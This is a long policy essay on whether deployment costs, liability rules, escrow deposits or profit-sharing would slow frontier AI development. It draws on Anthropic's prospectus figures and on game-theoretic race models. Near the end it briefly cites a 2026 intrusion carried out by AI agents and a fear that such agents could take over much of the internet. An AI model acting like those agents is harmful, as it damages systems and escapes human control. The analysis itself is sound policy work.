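In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether restraint in deployment would slow AI at all. They were responding to Katja Grace's essay on slowing AI, which peterhartree (2022) had reposted there.

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, had written that only some of the measures Grace listed would slow AI, by which he meant reducing the rate at which AI systems improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. Seo Sanghyeon replied that restraining deployment would reduce funding, so the best systems would improve more slowly. Seo asked whether Brundage thought that restraint wouldn't reduce funding, or that less funding wouldn't slow progress.

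Brundage had doubts about both steps. He answered that cheaper computing was an important cause of AI progress and had come mostly from the general chip industry, video games and weaker AI systems such as machine translation. He thought hiring, new algorithms and computing budgets depended only partly on deploying the most powerful models. Google, for example, got value from DeepMind through fairly specialized products such as speech synthesis, and some people regarded DeepMind as a long-term investment that didn't need immediate revenue. Brundage also thought companies could deploy more safely without giving up much, because safety work mainly lacked good ideas and people to carry them out. He warned several times that all of this might change.

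Since Brundage wrote, the situation has changed most for chips. He was already watching the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from data centers, which was about 93% by November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Progress in chips now depends heavily on demand for AI, although one developer's loss of income would hardly affect it. His point about patient investors still applies to some developers, but Anthropic's customers now pay for most of its research.

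### What customers pay for

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of that computing went to research and development and less than a third served customers.

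Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. So for each dollar customers paid, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving them and about 40 cents on other computing, mostly for research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company's operations still generated $3.9 billion in net cash, compared with a net outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

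The table shows how revenue and computing grew together. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The third-quarter computing figure is revenue divided by the ratio that the research firm Sacra gives.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Spending on computing | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
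| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its spending on computing by $4.3 billion. Some of the extra computing served the extra customers. But Anthropic was evidently willing to pay high prices for more, since Sacra reports that the company blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. This fits Seo's argument that money from deployment pays for progress, although it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have bought less computing if its customers had paid less.

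The income also depends on recent releases. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A developer that stopped releasing better models would soon face competitors selling the same abilities for much less. Its customers could also leave quickly. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

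Some deployment costs would affect only a small part of this income. For instance, if developers had to pay for misuse, they might turn away risky customers sooner. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. At 7%, losing all of these customers would have cost the company about $1.2 billion in the third quarter, less than 25% of its revenue growth. This supports Brundage's view that a company can deploy more safely without giving up much of its business.

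### Reserves and contracts

A developer can also pay for research with money it has already raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. In November it raised another $93.5 billion in a public share sale. The cash on hand and the money from the sale would together cover more than five and a half years of computing at the third-quarter rate, even with no income from customers, though the company would need other money for salaries and all other expenses. A one-time fine of a few billion dollars would therefore be unlikely to slow its research.

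A lasting loss of income would matter more because Anthropic has ordered far more computing than it uses now. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the company's commitments at $542 billion or more. Other totals run as high as Mowshowitz's $800 billion, partly because some include chip leases. Tully counts $441 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel, about twice its reserves after the share sale. The company told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

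These contracts delay the effect of lost income. About $417 billion of the commitments Forlini counts come from contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, and the rest from contracts starting between 2028 and 2031. If a government imposed a heavy release cost in 2027, Anthropic would already have ordered most of its computing for that year and would still owe much of the money. The cost would slow research only later, when the company signed fewer new contracts or could no longer afford its old ones.

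Even then, other developers might use the computing capacity that Anthropic gave up. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of Anthropic's capacity, but they also invest in the company, buy its models and compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might put their own needs first. If they took back capacity to train their own models, the industry's capability growth would fall by less than Anthropic's spending did.

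### What the fall in AI shares showed

By the time Anthropic sold its shares, investors were worried that spending on AI, which some estimates put above $1 trillion for 2026, was not producing returns quickly enough, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The sale took place in the Nasdaq's worst week since 2020, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic IPO sets record in week of 10% Nasdaq decline* (2026), but was still the largest share sale on record. Anthropic's shares fell about 10% the next day but stayed above the offering price.

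Nervous investors had left Anthropic's IPO as the only big technology listing of the autumn, according to *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*. Reuters reports that many AI and infrastructure companies postponed their own listings until 2027.

A leading developer can therefore raise very large sums in a bad market, which supports Brundage's argument. But investors were paying for expected income from released models. Anthropic's first-half revenue had grown about 14-fold in a year, and its shares traded at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. Kaush Amin of US Bank told Reuters that this valuation "assumes years of rapid growth".

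If a deployment cost permanently reduced Anthropic's sales by a tenth and investors still valued the company at 40 times sales, its market value would fall by about $120 billion, more than the $93.5 billion it raised in November. To raise that amount again, it would have to sell about 11% more shares than before. Existing shareholders would dislike that, but the research could continue. If investors also concluded from the cost that growth was ending, they would value the company at a lower multiple of sales, and it might not be able to raise that much.

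OpenAI has depended on investors much more. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts published by the writer Ed Zitron and discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Revenue therefore covered 38% of its costs. A $1 billion deployment cost would have increased its operating loss by just 5%, so the direct effect would have been small as long as investors kept funding the company. A company in that position is in more danger from investors becoming less willing to fund it than from the deployment cost itself.

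Google can still pay for AI research out of its other businesses, as it could when Brundage wrote. A cost that reduced every developer's AI income by the same proportion would probably slow Google least. Seo's argument seems right about Anthropic over several years, but weaker for a company with another source of money.

### Progress from better algorithms

Having less money for computing slows capability growth only to the extent that computing drives that growth. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

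*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer could train an equally capable model with about a sixth of the computing power needed a year earlier.

AI now speeds up this research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. A developer gets that help from its internal models whether or not it sells them.

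Anthropic seems to regard having AI improve AI as the center of its business. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to do this, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this will probably cut almost anything else before it cuts research.

But developing better algorithms takes compute. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers usually test an idea by training one model with it and another without it, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. AI agents that write code and run experiments need compute too. This is partly why Calero wants to limit research compute. He estimates that final training runs use only about a tenth of it, so a developer that had to make large cuts would have to cut experiments.

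### How much delay lost income might cause

Researchers often combine the two sources of progress into *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer's computing power triples in a year and its algorithms become 6 times as efficient, its effective compute grows 18-fold.

Now suppose that a deployment cost reduces the developer's income so much that its computing power grows only 2-fold. If its algorithms improve as fast as before, effective compute grows 12-fold. The time it takes to achieve what would have been a year's progress is

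12 months × log(18) ÷ log(12) ≈ 14 months.

The developer loses about two months for each year of progress. After three years' worth of progress, it would be about six months behind, which is within the AI Futures Project's range for the current American lead over China.

The example assumes that both kinds of growth are steady, that capability depends only on effective compute and that the loss of income takes effect immediately. It also assumes that algorithms improve just as quickly with less computing power, an assumption relaxed in the table.

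| Case | Growth in computing | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of income | 3-fold | 6-fold | 18-fold | 12 months |
| Only computing slows | 2-fold | 6-fold | 12-fold | 14 months |
| Algorithms slow a little too | 2-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold | 15 months |
| Algorithms slow a lot | 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 19 months |

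The true delay depends on how many fewer discoveries a developer would make with less computing power. It would probably drop its least promising experiments first, so losing a third of its computing power should reduce its discoveries by less than a third. Scarcity might also push it toward methods that need less computing power, as Bornstein and Bedi argue happened at DeepSeek. The last row therefore seems to overstate how much algorithmic progress would slow, at least for the first few years.

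If AI speeds up algorithmic research, lost income could matter even less. Suppose algorithmic progress runs twice as fast, so efficiency grows 36-fold a year instead of 6-fold. Effective compute would then grow 108-fold a year with 3-fold growth in computing power, or 72-fold with 2-fold growth. At the slower rate, a 108-fold gain would take about 13 months instead of 12. The delay would be larger if the faster research needed more computing power, which seems likely when much of the work consists of running AI agents.

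Slowing the growth of computing from 3-fold to 2-fold would also take a very large cost. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing. At constant prices, tripling its computing power would raise that to about $120 billion, and doubling it would raise spending to $80 billion. The deployment cost would have to leave the company $40 billion a year short, and investors would have to refuse to make up the difference. A 3% tax on revenue would take about $2 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, or $6 billion if revenue tripled. A punitive award of $100 billion, like the one in the example of Weil's formula, would be large enough, but a company that expected such an award would probably change its plans long before it had to pay.

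### Data that only customers can supply

Developers also get information from the models they release. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that developers can't build AI that is superhuman in most fields without deploying it widely, even if they fully automate AI research.

Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practice. Programmers have left a huge record of their work on the internet, so models can practice programming. For most other jobs, the internet holds advice and commentary but no record of someone doing the work. Reed compares training today's models for those jobs to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Such a program could write well about strategy and still play badly.

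Better algorithms wouldn't solve this, he argues, because a model can't learn efficiently from data that doesn't exist. He also doesn't expect simulations to replace customers. AI researchers working alone in a data center couldn't tell whether their simulation of a business was accurate, and nobody knows what people will buy until somebody offers it to them. Even in programming, he notes, on one popular benchmark the people who maintain the software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

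If Reed is right, a cost that kept models off the market would slow their progress in fields such as sales, management and military planning, however much money the developer had. He admits that parts of the argument are guesswork. Developers can also pay experts to create practice tasks, and he describes a company whose engineers spend about a week building each one. That is slow, but a developer with more than $200 billion could pay for a great many tasks.

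The argument applies least to AI research. Much of that work is programming, and the developer's own staff can supply the tasks and judge the results. The acceleration METR measured was also on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to practice without customers. A cost on release might therefore slow progress in jobs that depend on dealing with people but barely slow it in AI research.

Reed suggests that developers might do best to take over whole lines of business and collect the data themselves. A cost on selling models to other companies would make that more attractive. The effect of the cost would also depend on whether it reduced sales or prevented them. Developers learn only from customers who agree to share their data, and a modest number of those might be enough to show where a model fails. Many of these customers would remain if prices rose, but a developer that never released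 the model would have none.

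## Whether a cost delays release when developers are racing

A penalty big enough to delay a lone developer may not delay one that fears losing its market to a competitor. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that two players racing for a large enough prize will ignore even the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them both.

### Why the catastrophe cancels out

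The prize in Tan's model is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. Two equal players compete to release it first. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of the prize.
- I is the investment the winner makes to release its system.
- p is the probability that the system is safe.
- D is what each player loses if the system is unsafe and causes a catastrophe.
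- S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser.

The player that releases first expects to gain

(1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I,

and the other player expects

S × p × V − (1 − p) × D.

A player races once winning is worth more than losing. The expected cost of the catastrophe, (1 − p) × D, is the same for both players because both suffer it whoever releases. It therefore cancels out of the comparison, and the players race when

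V > I ÷ (p × (1 − 2S)).

Suppose I is 10, p is 0.9, D is 100 and the loser gets nothing. The players race for any prize worth more than 11.1. If the prize is worth 20, the winner expects to gain 18 from it but lose 10 to the investment and 10 to catastrophe, for a net loss of 2. The loser expects to lose 10, so each player would rather release than let the other do it, although both would be better off if neither did.

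Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 11.1 to 22.2, the prize at which the winner breaks even. Doubling D raises the upper end to 33.3 but leaves the lower end at 11.1, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without making any developer wait.

Someone who cared equally about both players would count the catastrophe twice and release only if

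V > (I + 2 × (1 − p) × D) ÷ p,

which is 33.3 in the example.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect peace as long as its enemy fears retaliation. There, a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. Waiting offers no such protection in his AI race, because he assumes the rival will release anyway. He acknowledges that an earlier RAND study reached a different conclusion by letting the players choose before the race began. They could then cooperate if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of winning.

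### A penalty for the winner

A government can break the symmetry by penalizing only the player that releases. If the winner must pay P when its system proves unsafe, the racing threshold becomes

(I + (1 − p) × P) ÷ (p × (1 − 2S)).

A penalty of 50 raises the threshold from 11.1 to 16.7, and a penalty of 200 raises it to the socially best level of 33.3. Tan calls the penalty of 200 the double liability rule because it is twice D. It amounts to ordinary full liability, since 2D is the total harm when there are only two players. If the catastrophe also hurt bystanders, the penalty would have to cover their losses too.

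Each threshold is a prize value, so the length of the delay depends on how fast the prize grows. If the prize doubled in value every year, a penalty of 50 would delay release by seven months and a penalty of 200 by 19 months. But if the prize is already above the threshold, the penalty causes no delay. Stopping a race for a prize worth 1,000 would take a penalty of 8,900. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to sell shares.

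Tan himself doubts that a penalty is enough when losing the race means losing everything. A leader might then see the penalty as "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance".

### Posting the money before release

Tan wants the developer to post the money before release to make sure it can pay. The developer could use an escrow account held by an independent custodian, or a catastrophe bond, which puts the money in a legally separate company. Outside investors normally supply the money for a catastrophe bond and lose it if the disaster happens, but Tan would require the developer to supply it, which limits moral hazard.

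Tan writes that the developer forfeits the deposit if it releases without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. His equation doesn't match this rule. It charges the developer P only with probability 1 − p, as if the developer lost the deposit only when the system proved unsafe. If an uncertified release always cost the developer its deposit, the threshold would be

(I + P) ÷ (p × (1 − 2S)).

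The difference is large.

| Deposit | Racing threshold if lost only when the system is unsafe | Racing threshold if lost on any uncertified release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| 50 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 200 | 33.3 | 233.3 |

If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 20 has the same effect as a deposit of 200 when forfeiture is uncertain. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe and recommends his rule mainly for disasters that people would survive. Certain forfeiture makes the idea more practical because the deposit only has to match the expected harm.

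But under certain forfeiture, a developer with a certificate loses only the interest on its money, so it has no more reason to exceed the certificate's safety requirements than it would under Ball's safe harbour. A deposit that the developer loses when its system causes harm still penalizes the developer if the certifier wrongly approved the system. Such mistakes are likely enough to matter. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) show how tests can underestimate a model's dangers or find them late, and they name competition between laboratories as one cause.

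A large deposit could also slow research directly. Posting $100 billion would tie up about 45% of the money Anthropic had after its share sale, and a poorer competitor might not be able to post it.

### If waiting makes the model safer

For his thresholds, Tan treats p as fixed when the players choose. Elsewhere in the paper he assumes that p rises with time spent on safety research, but he leaves finding the best release date to future work. Treating p as fixed matters because D no longer cancels out if a developer can reduce the risk by waiting.

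Suppose the prize is worth 100 and more tests would raise p from 0.9 to 0.95. The other values are as before. A developer that releases now expects to gain 70. If it waits, it expects to gain 80 if it still wins, but to lose 10 if its rival releases an untested system first. It should therefore wait if the rival has less than an 11% chance of releasing first. The table shows how that threshold changes.

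| Case | Highest chance of losing the race at which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| D is 100, no penalty | 11% |
| D is 1,000, no penalty | 41% |
| D is 100, penalty of 200 if the system is unsafe | 25% |
| D is 100, deposit of 20 lost on release without the tests | 33% |

The developer is now more willing to wait when the potential catastrophe is worse. The penalties also make it more willing to wait, and their effect is larger than the table shows if they also apply to the rival, because the rival is then less likely to rush. None of the penalties would delay a developer that was almost sure its rival was about to release.

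### A penalty on only one player

Tan describes his players as sovereign, and his main example is the race between the United States and China. No regulator can fine both countries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes a new hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, but the hotline can't be used to collect penalties.

Suppose that only the American player in the model faces a penalty of 200, so it won't race for a prize worth less than 33.3. If the Chinese player knows about the penalty and believes in it, it has no reason to hurry and can wait until the prize reaches 22.2, when release becomes profitable for it. Release would still come later than with no penalty, but China would win, which is why the political argument about competition with China is so persuasive.

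The problem is smaller among American developers. Congress could impose the same deposit on all of them, so none would have to fear that a domestic competitor was exempt.

### Rivals that watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops Tan's assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless. It models two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Capabilities can grow at a rate of up to 1, while safety research advances at a steady rate g. Whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at a rate α when its own capabilities advance at full speed, and shrink at a rate β when its rival's do.

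In the simplest case, the risk is a constant λ per year, and it determines what the companies do:

- If λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), they race.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g) × α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is higher still, only keeping pace is stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

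Suppose that α is 50% a year, β is 30% and g is 0.6. The companies race if the risk is below 8% a year and can hold back if it is higher. Above 20%, constant racing is no longer stable. In contrast to Tan's result, more danger makes these companies more careful, because a leader that slows down lowers the risk immediately and may persuade its rival to slow down too.

In this model, a tax that took the same share of profits from every company would change nothing, because it would reduce the rewards of racing and of restraint equally. A tax that took a larger share of the profits from more capable models would reduce α. If α fell from 50% to 40%, the lower cutoff would fall from 8% to 4%. At a risk of 5%, the companies could then agree to hold back, whereas before the tax they would have raced.

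Restraint is harder when a company can hide its internal models until it deploys them, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, if the risk is 10% a year and companies discount future profits at 25% a year, restraint can last only if the gap between developing and deploying a model is less than about 16 months. If the risk is 9% a year, the limit is about eight months. A cost that delays release while research continues would lengthen this gap, so it could encourage racing inside the laboratories unless developers also had to disclose what their internal models could do.

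Distrust can have the same effect. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, each company worries that its rival might be the kind that never stops. If the worry is strong enough, both continue until disaster strikes. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a company that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

Tan's players are also equal, while real developers are usually ahead or behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. This finding came from exploratory analysis, and the participants were not running AI companies. But it is a reason to worry about a deposit that only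 the richest developer could easily afford, because it might leave the others further behind and more willing to take risks.

### Do small disasters deter anyone?

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster won't frighten developers into cooperating, though many people expect it to. A small disaster might convince players that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out. The disaster could even speed up the race if each player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because releasing first then seems to reduce the danger. If a player thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has 85%, its racing threshold falls from 11.1 to 5.6. If it then learns that D is 200, the threshold falls to zero.

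The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was a partial test of whether a cost slows developers who are racing. It did little damage, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one behind the intrusion could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

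Developers can endorse a slower pace more easily than they can slow down alone. Admitting outside evaluators was the only step in Amodei's plan that Anthropic took by itself. Limits on the speed of development would need the participation of the other companies and, for some measures, the government. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, the profit motive and President Trump's resistance among the obstacles. Karpf points out that the company proposing the slowdown was winning the race.

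But OpenAI and Anthropic did each interrupt some training, which Tan's model does not allow for. The model fits the other events better, since Tan accepts that a disaster could matter if it led governments to change what developers stand to gain or lose. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation that included speed limits on AI that improves itself.

### When each team chooses its own safety

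In an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), developers decide how much safety to sacrifice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

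If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each sets its safety at μ ÷ (e × n), up to 1. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety is its capability lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
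| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does having fewer teams in both of these cases. Publishing the teams' capabilities makes it more dangerous, because a team with a small lead learns that taking many precautions could lose it the race. Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's later model because developers can slow down in response to a rival's restraint, which these teams can't do because they choose only once.

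Armstrong and colleagues don't include a penalty, but one is easy to add. Suppose that a winner whose AI causes a disaster must pay P times the value of the prize. If enmity is 1 and no team knows the capabilities, each team's safety becomes

μ ÷ n + P ÷ (1 + P),

up to a maximum of 1. With five teams and μ equal to 1, a penalty as large as the prize raises safety from 0.2 to 0.7 and cuts the probability of disaster from 80% to 30%. So a penalty can make a race much safer even if the teams are as determined to win as before. The teams must be able to pay, however, and a penalty as large as the prize would be enormous if the prize were anything like what AI companies promise their investors.

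### Sharing the prize

Governments could also increase the share of the prize that goes to the loser. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. Tan uses this idea to raise S, the loser's share. In his example, if the loser gets a third of the prize, racing starts only at the socially best threshold of 33.3. If the players split the prize equally, neither has any reason to race.

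However, O'Keefe and colleagues would give the money to good causes, while S in Tan's model goes to the rival. If the winner gave a third of the prize to causes that neither player cared about, the threshold would rise only to 16.7. Reaching 33.3 would require giving away two-thirds of the prize.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds donations to Armstrong and colleagues' model and accounts for how much the companies value the causes. Suppose two companies with public capabilities and an enmity of 1 each pledge to donate half the prize if they win, to causes they value half as much as keeping the money. The pledges lower the probability of disaster from 67% to 52%. They also raise each company's expected gain from 17% to 24% of the prize, because disaster is less likely to destroy the prize and the loser gets some benefit from the donations.

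Companies might therefore join voluntarily, especially when the race is dangerous. But each would prefer that the clause bind only its competitors, so Bova and colleagues suggest that it not take effect until every competitor has signed. Making the winner pay is harder, because a company that had just built the most powerful technology in history might be able to obstruct any court that tried to enforce the pledge.

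The clause would also do less than a deposit to slow research in the meantime. It applies only to extremely large profits, so it would take nothing from the revenue that pays for research today. It might still make investors less willing to fund developers, because they invest partly for the chance of such profits.

Some sharing may happen without a clause if several companies end up selling similar systems. A smaller penalty is then enough to deter racing, since a developer that finishes second still has a business. In Tan's example, a loser's share of 20% raises the racing threshold from 11.1 to 18.5. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a leading country and a weaker one in which the size of the winner's advantage varies, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

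## Whether developers respond by making their systems safer

In most models of AI races, a developer can respond to a penalty only by waiting or taking more care. A real developer has at least six options:

- spend more on safety
- delay the release, with or without using the time for tests
- stop serving a country or a group of users
- write contracts that make customers pay for accidents
- raise prices and carry on as before
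- hide evidence of harm

Supporters of liability hope it will increase safety spending, but a developer might spend the money on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits, while neglecting catastrophes. A developer that leaves a market protects the people who lose access but doesn't change the model for everyone else. Economic theories conflict about safety spending, and AI companies have a short record in which almost every change has more than one possible cause.

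### When one company builds on another's model

Many businesses build products on another company's model, so the company best placed to make the model safer may not be the one that pays when it fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, analyzes this problem. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The companies act in this order:

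1. The provider of the model decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The agencies bear all the direct costs of accidents, such as fines and lost reputation, but the provider can charge more for a model that causes the agencies less trouble.

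For each unit an agency sells, its accident costs are

b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β.

- n is the provider's safety training and k is the agency's own.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the agency's work.
- β measures how quickly training reduces accidents.
- b measures how costly accidents are.

An agency adds training until another unit would cost more than it saves. It therefore aims for the same total of k + n^ρ however much the provider has done, where k is the agency's training and n is the provider's. Suppose the target is 10 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider does 25 units of training, they count as 5, and each agency adds 5 more. If it does 49, they count as 7, and each agency adds 3. The chatbots become safer than the agencies' target only if the provider does more than 100 units. Below that, its work saves the agencies money without preventing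 any more accidents.

The agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with lower accident costs can take customers from the others. The provider may spend too little. Suppose extra training would cost it $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. If bargaining gives the provider half of any savings, it can raise its fees by only $5 million in total, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by paying the $6 million together, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided whether to do the training.

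### Making the provider liable

Tsoy also considers a provider that has to pay for accidents. In this version, the incentive to invest in safety depends on

(m − u) × (b + p).

Here m is the margin between the most a customer would pay and the unavoidable cost of serving that customer, and b is the agency's accident cost from the earlier formula. Liability adds p, the provider's payments for accidents that training can prevent, and u, its payments for accidents that no training could prevent. The payments in p make safety more valuable, but those in u reduce sales and profits, so the provider has less to protect.

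Suppose m is 50 cents, b is 4 cents and p is 1 cent. Without liability, the incentive is 50 × 4, or 200. With liability, it rises to 45 × 5, or 225, if u is 5 cents, but falls to 35 × 5, or 175, if u is 15 cents. In this example, liability reduces safety spending only if u is more than ten times p. The required ratio is always large because the model assumes that preventable accident costs are small compared with the margin. Tsoy leaves open which effect is stronger, but on his assumptions liability should usually increase safety.

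If the law transfers existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and nothing else changes. This assumes that the provider and each agency negotiate the fee and the agency's safety work together, with a good idea of what accidents will cost. It also doesn't apply when a model hurts strangers who previously had no claim against anyone, because liability then creates a new cost for the two companies to reduce.

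Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer as safety training increases. He explicitly excludes catastrophes. He also assumes that a company can add safety training without making the model less useful. Even for ordinary errors, safer models can lead to some extra accidents, because they lower the agencies' costs and the agencies then sell more.

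### A safety rule that reduces safety

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety work, although a very strict one could drive companies out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak standard can reduce safety. They analyze two companies, a provider and a specialist, that first agree how to split the revenue. The provider then builds an AI model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company, with severe penalties for missing it.

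In their main example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table gives the results if the companies split the revenue equally. The requirement of 0.38 is an extra case, calculated in the same way.

| Requirement | Safety added by provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
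| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the safety of whatever it receives, so any safety work by the provider makes the final product safer and brings in more revenue. If a rule requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the provider can leave all the safety work to the specialist, which complies because it still makes a tiny profit. Any rule that applies only to the specialist and requires a level between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than having no rule.

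Strong requirements on both companies double the product's safety and raise each company's profit by a third. Each company would have liked the other to do more, but neither could trust the other to keep a promise to do so. The requirements enforce that promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Two assumptions explain most of the difference from Tsoy's results. In his model, even without a rule, the agencies make up for a provider that does too little safety work, so a standard below their target has no effect and a higher one raises the target. In the other model, the specialist does so only when the law requires it. Tsoy's provider also negotiates its fees after doing its safety work, so it earns less if it does less, whereas the other provider secures its share of the revenue before it does that work.

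Tsoy's timing seems more realistic for customers that can renegotiate or switch when a new model comes out. A small business that has to accept a dominant provider's terms may be more like the specialist. Laufer and colleagues find that the range of harmful requirements widens as the provider's share of revenue grows.

Their rule sets a minimum standard rather than imposing liability for every accident, but negligence law can work similarly. If courts asked only whether the hospital using an AI model had taken reasonable care, the model's provider might leave the safety work to the hospital. Both theoretical models suggest putting some of the duty on the provider.

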